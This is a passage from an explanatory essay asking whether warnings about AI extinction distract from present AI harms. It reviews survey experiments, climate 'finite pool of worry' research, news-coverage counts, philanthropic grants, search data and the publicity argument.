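| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
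| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that a change this large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many can produce some low P-values by chance, so the values here are adjusted.

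Six of the seven changes in ratings of present harms were increases, whereas the ratings should have fallen if fear of extinction pushed out other worries. In February, people who had read about extinction thought AI significantly more capable of causing present harms, which fits Mowshowitz's view that worries reinforce each other. The increase in June was smaller and could easily have been chance.

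The exception is the 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed significance. It fits the opposite view, that present harms seem minor next to extinction. The June experiment measured impact again and found a slight rise. The two results differ by more than chance would usually explain. The questionnaire may have contributed, since each person in May rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while everyone in June rated all of them. It may also matter that half the people in the May experiment were British.

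The June experiment was large enough for its finding of no effect to be informative. Based on a calculation from its published figures, the results would be hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales people used to rate capability, likelihood and impact.

Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than of causing a catastrophe, and that these harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be far worse than biased software. The rating scale stopped at 10, which may have left too little room to express the difference.

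The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which the text summarizes as no "consistent evidence" of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talking about long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

The experiments have limits as a test of the critics' case. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. Real decisions often involve trade-offs, as when someone with one free evening a month for campaigning has to choose a cause.

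Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they judged the distraction claim by the ratings. A signature on such a general petition wouldn't show which harm the signer cared about. A survey of the public also can't show how editors choose front-page stories or how legislators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

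### Which warnings make people want to act

Messages about existential risk did badly in a survey that made people choose between different messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

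Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages per theme is a small sample. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, people chose the other mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. A different message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

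People who choose a message in a survey also may not act on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and Scala, who wrote the paper, work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to mobilise the public on AI risk. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and argue that public pressure over jobs and children could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also help prevent a catastrophe. Campaigners have good reason to test which messages work, but the survey's result supports a strategy the paper argues for at length, so it would be useful for someone who isn't campaigning on the issue to repeat the test.

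Both studies can be right because they measure different things. A parent who reads about extinction may become more worried about it and stay just as worried about chatbots that befriend children. The same parent may still choose the message about children when asked to pick one that would make them write to a politician. The forced choice therefore shows which concerns are stronger, but not whether hearing about one makes people worry less about another.

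Both studies also found that most people care more about immediate harms than distant ones. This weakens the claim that warnings about distant harms distract the public, because warnings that people find less compelling are unlikely to displace their other concerns. They could still distract journalists or officials, whom neither study examined.

### The finite pool of worry

Before the debate about AI, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. Research on the 2008 recession supported this. Concern about climate change declined, and some people began to doubt that the problem was real or serious.

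COVID-19 was a much harder test of the idea. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. If worry were a fixed quantity, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply.

Concern about climate change stayed almost the same. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought it was showed no significant change. The fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and caused by humans.

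Even in lockdown, 55 per cent considered climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, compared with 33 per cent for COVID-19. For the UK alone, the two were almost level, at 42 and 43 per cent.

But people did talk about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets posted in the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent between March 2019 and February 2020 to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets with the word "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of all tweets in those later months, so the climate share did not fall simply because covid tweets took up much of the total. The end of the mass climate protests of 2019 may explain part of the fall.

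*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of what worries young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. It does cite studies in which worry about climate change declined during the pandemic, and others in which it declined during armed conflicts.

These results are an imperfect guide to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in the UK. Newer concerns about AI might be easier to displace. But worries about AI often concern the same companies, so they can reinforce each other more easily than worries about a virus and a warming climate can.

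The tweets show why surveys of concern aren't enough on their own. People can stay just as worried about a problem while talking about it less than half as often, so a politician who judges public opinion by posts would think they had stopped caring.

### What the news covers

Counts of articles up to 2025 suggest that stories about speculative AI futures don't take up enough of the news to crowd out other AI stories.

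The broadest count is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk.

| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
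| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count under several headings. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 per cent of the AI articles in the sample. Discrimination and privacy each appeared in nearly twice as many. The critics have a better case on the environment, since articles on existential risk outnumbered those on environmental damage by almost four to one, but that doesn't show that one subject took space from the other.

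The percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, classified most of the harms. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 harms by hand and compared GPT-4o's answers with their own. The model scored 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and it put about 15 per cent of the harms in plainly wrong categories. The researchers kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. The remaining errors could move the percentage for existential risk up or down by a few points, but they are unlikely to hide a subject that dominates the news. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

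The same team used a different classification in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 12,385 articles from six countries. This time GPT-4o scored 0.90 against human coders. Among American articles that reported harms, 37 per cent covered socioeconomic or environmental harms, 31 per cent malicious use, and 20 per cent discrimination or toxic content.

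Another 20 per cent covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category includes both extinction and ordinary malfunctions, so the 20 per cent isn't the share for extinction alone. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about catastrophe, and left-leaning ones about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. The study uses the same news database and period as the 27-country study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

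In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined a longer record from a single newspaper. Of 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, 7,787 contained both a word for AI and a word for risk. Shen used a statistical method to find 18 recurring topics in these articles, dropped four that had little to do with AI risk, and matched the rest to a standard list of dangers. Ten of the remaining 14 topics matched socioeconomic and environmental harm. None matched AI system safety, but none matched discrimination either.

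This doesn't mean the Journal ignored either subject. One of the articles was about an AI pioneer's continuing fear of human extinction. The method finds broad themes and can miss subjects that appear only occasionally. A business newspaper is also likely to give unusual weight to economic risks.

Shen also shows how much the space for such news can grow. Articles that mentioned both AI and risk rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, about a 25-fold increase. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage also grew in the months after November 2022. The growth was so large that almost any subject connected with AI got more space than before, even if its share of AI coverage fell. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term ones after ChatGPT's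 release. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

Much AI news is about business. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60 per cent of AI articles were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies, mostly from before the boom in generative AI, found that coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of three leading American newspapers, in which most of the 399 articles studied appeared in the business and technology sections.

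Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from the same three newspapers, published in the year before the generative AI boom. The coverage was more cautious than Nielsen's account suggests, but it too emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. It was more positive when only a tool's developers or sellers discussed it.

The most recent large count is by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and rated 57 per cent of them positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. A story about a wrongly refused loan may therefore compete for coverage more often with a product launch than with a warning of extinction.

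None of these studies tests displacement itself. Testing it would mean finding days when a big extinction story broke and checking whether editors dropped or delayed reports on present harms. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item few people read. The counts end in 2025 at the latest, so they don't cover 2026, when headlines about OpenAI's hacking models turned a once speculative danger into news.

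### Searches, grants and laws

Warnings about extinction suddenly became prominent in spring 2023, so that year gives some idea of how funders and governments respond. Groups that work on present harms did not obviously lose money. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. It had given the group $570,000 over five years in 2021, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. The foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

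These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so they may have planned some of this money before the warnings began. They might also have given more without the warnings.

Government action in 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

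The summit is the critics' best example, because the ministers who attended could have spent those two days on something else, but it doesn't show that they would have spent them on discrimination. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

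Google searches from 2022 and 2023 show no general displacement either. A late-2023 analysis estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 related subjects, people and organisations, after allowing for overall interest in AI. It found no clear effect for ten of them. As interest in existential risk rose, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1.

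A critic and a campaign group gained search interest while two of the subjects they care about lost a little. Bender and Narayanan also began to gain Twitter followers faster that spring, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to answer the warnings. A critic can become better known by arguing about extinction without drawing more attention to biased software. But the estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI.

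People later searched more in response to a present harm than a future one. Trippenbach and colleagues examined Google data up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when researchers and executives published their one-sentence statement, but stayed rare overall. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide that his family's lawsuit linked to a chatbot. More than two years of warnings about extinction had not stopped people from responding to that story. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting political interest.

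### Publicity and blame

According to the publicity argument, warnings of extinction bring AI companies money and influence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. Investment rose at about the same time as the warnings, but the paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted investment, the investment sped up AI development, and the faster development made more people worry about extinction.

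Even if warnings attract investors, present harms may not get less attention, because a company with more money and customers may also attract more reporters and lawsuits. The paper gives more weight to the critics' point about influence, accepting that executives who resist regulation while asking to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. Carma's figures suggest that executives mostly promote AI with optimism, but don't show which message brings in more money. Researchers could compare how investors respond to a company's warnings and to its ordinary product announcements.

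There is even less evidence on blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organisations can overstate how independent their AI systems are and so hide the human decisions behind them. It also suggests that humanlike descriptions make speculative dangers more vivid, but says their causal role needs more research.
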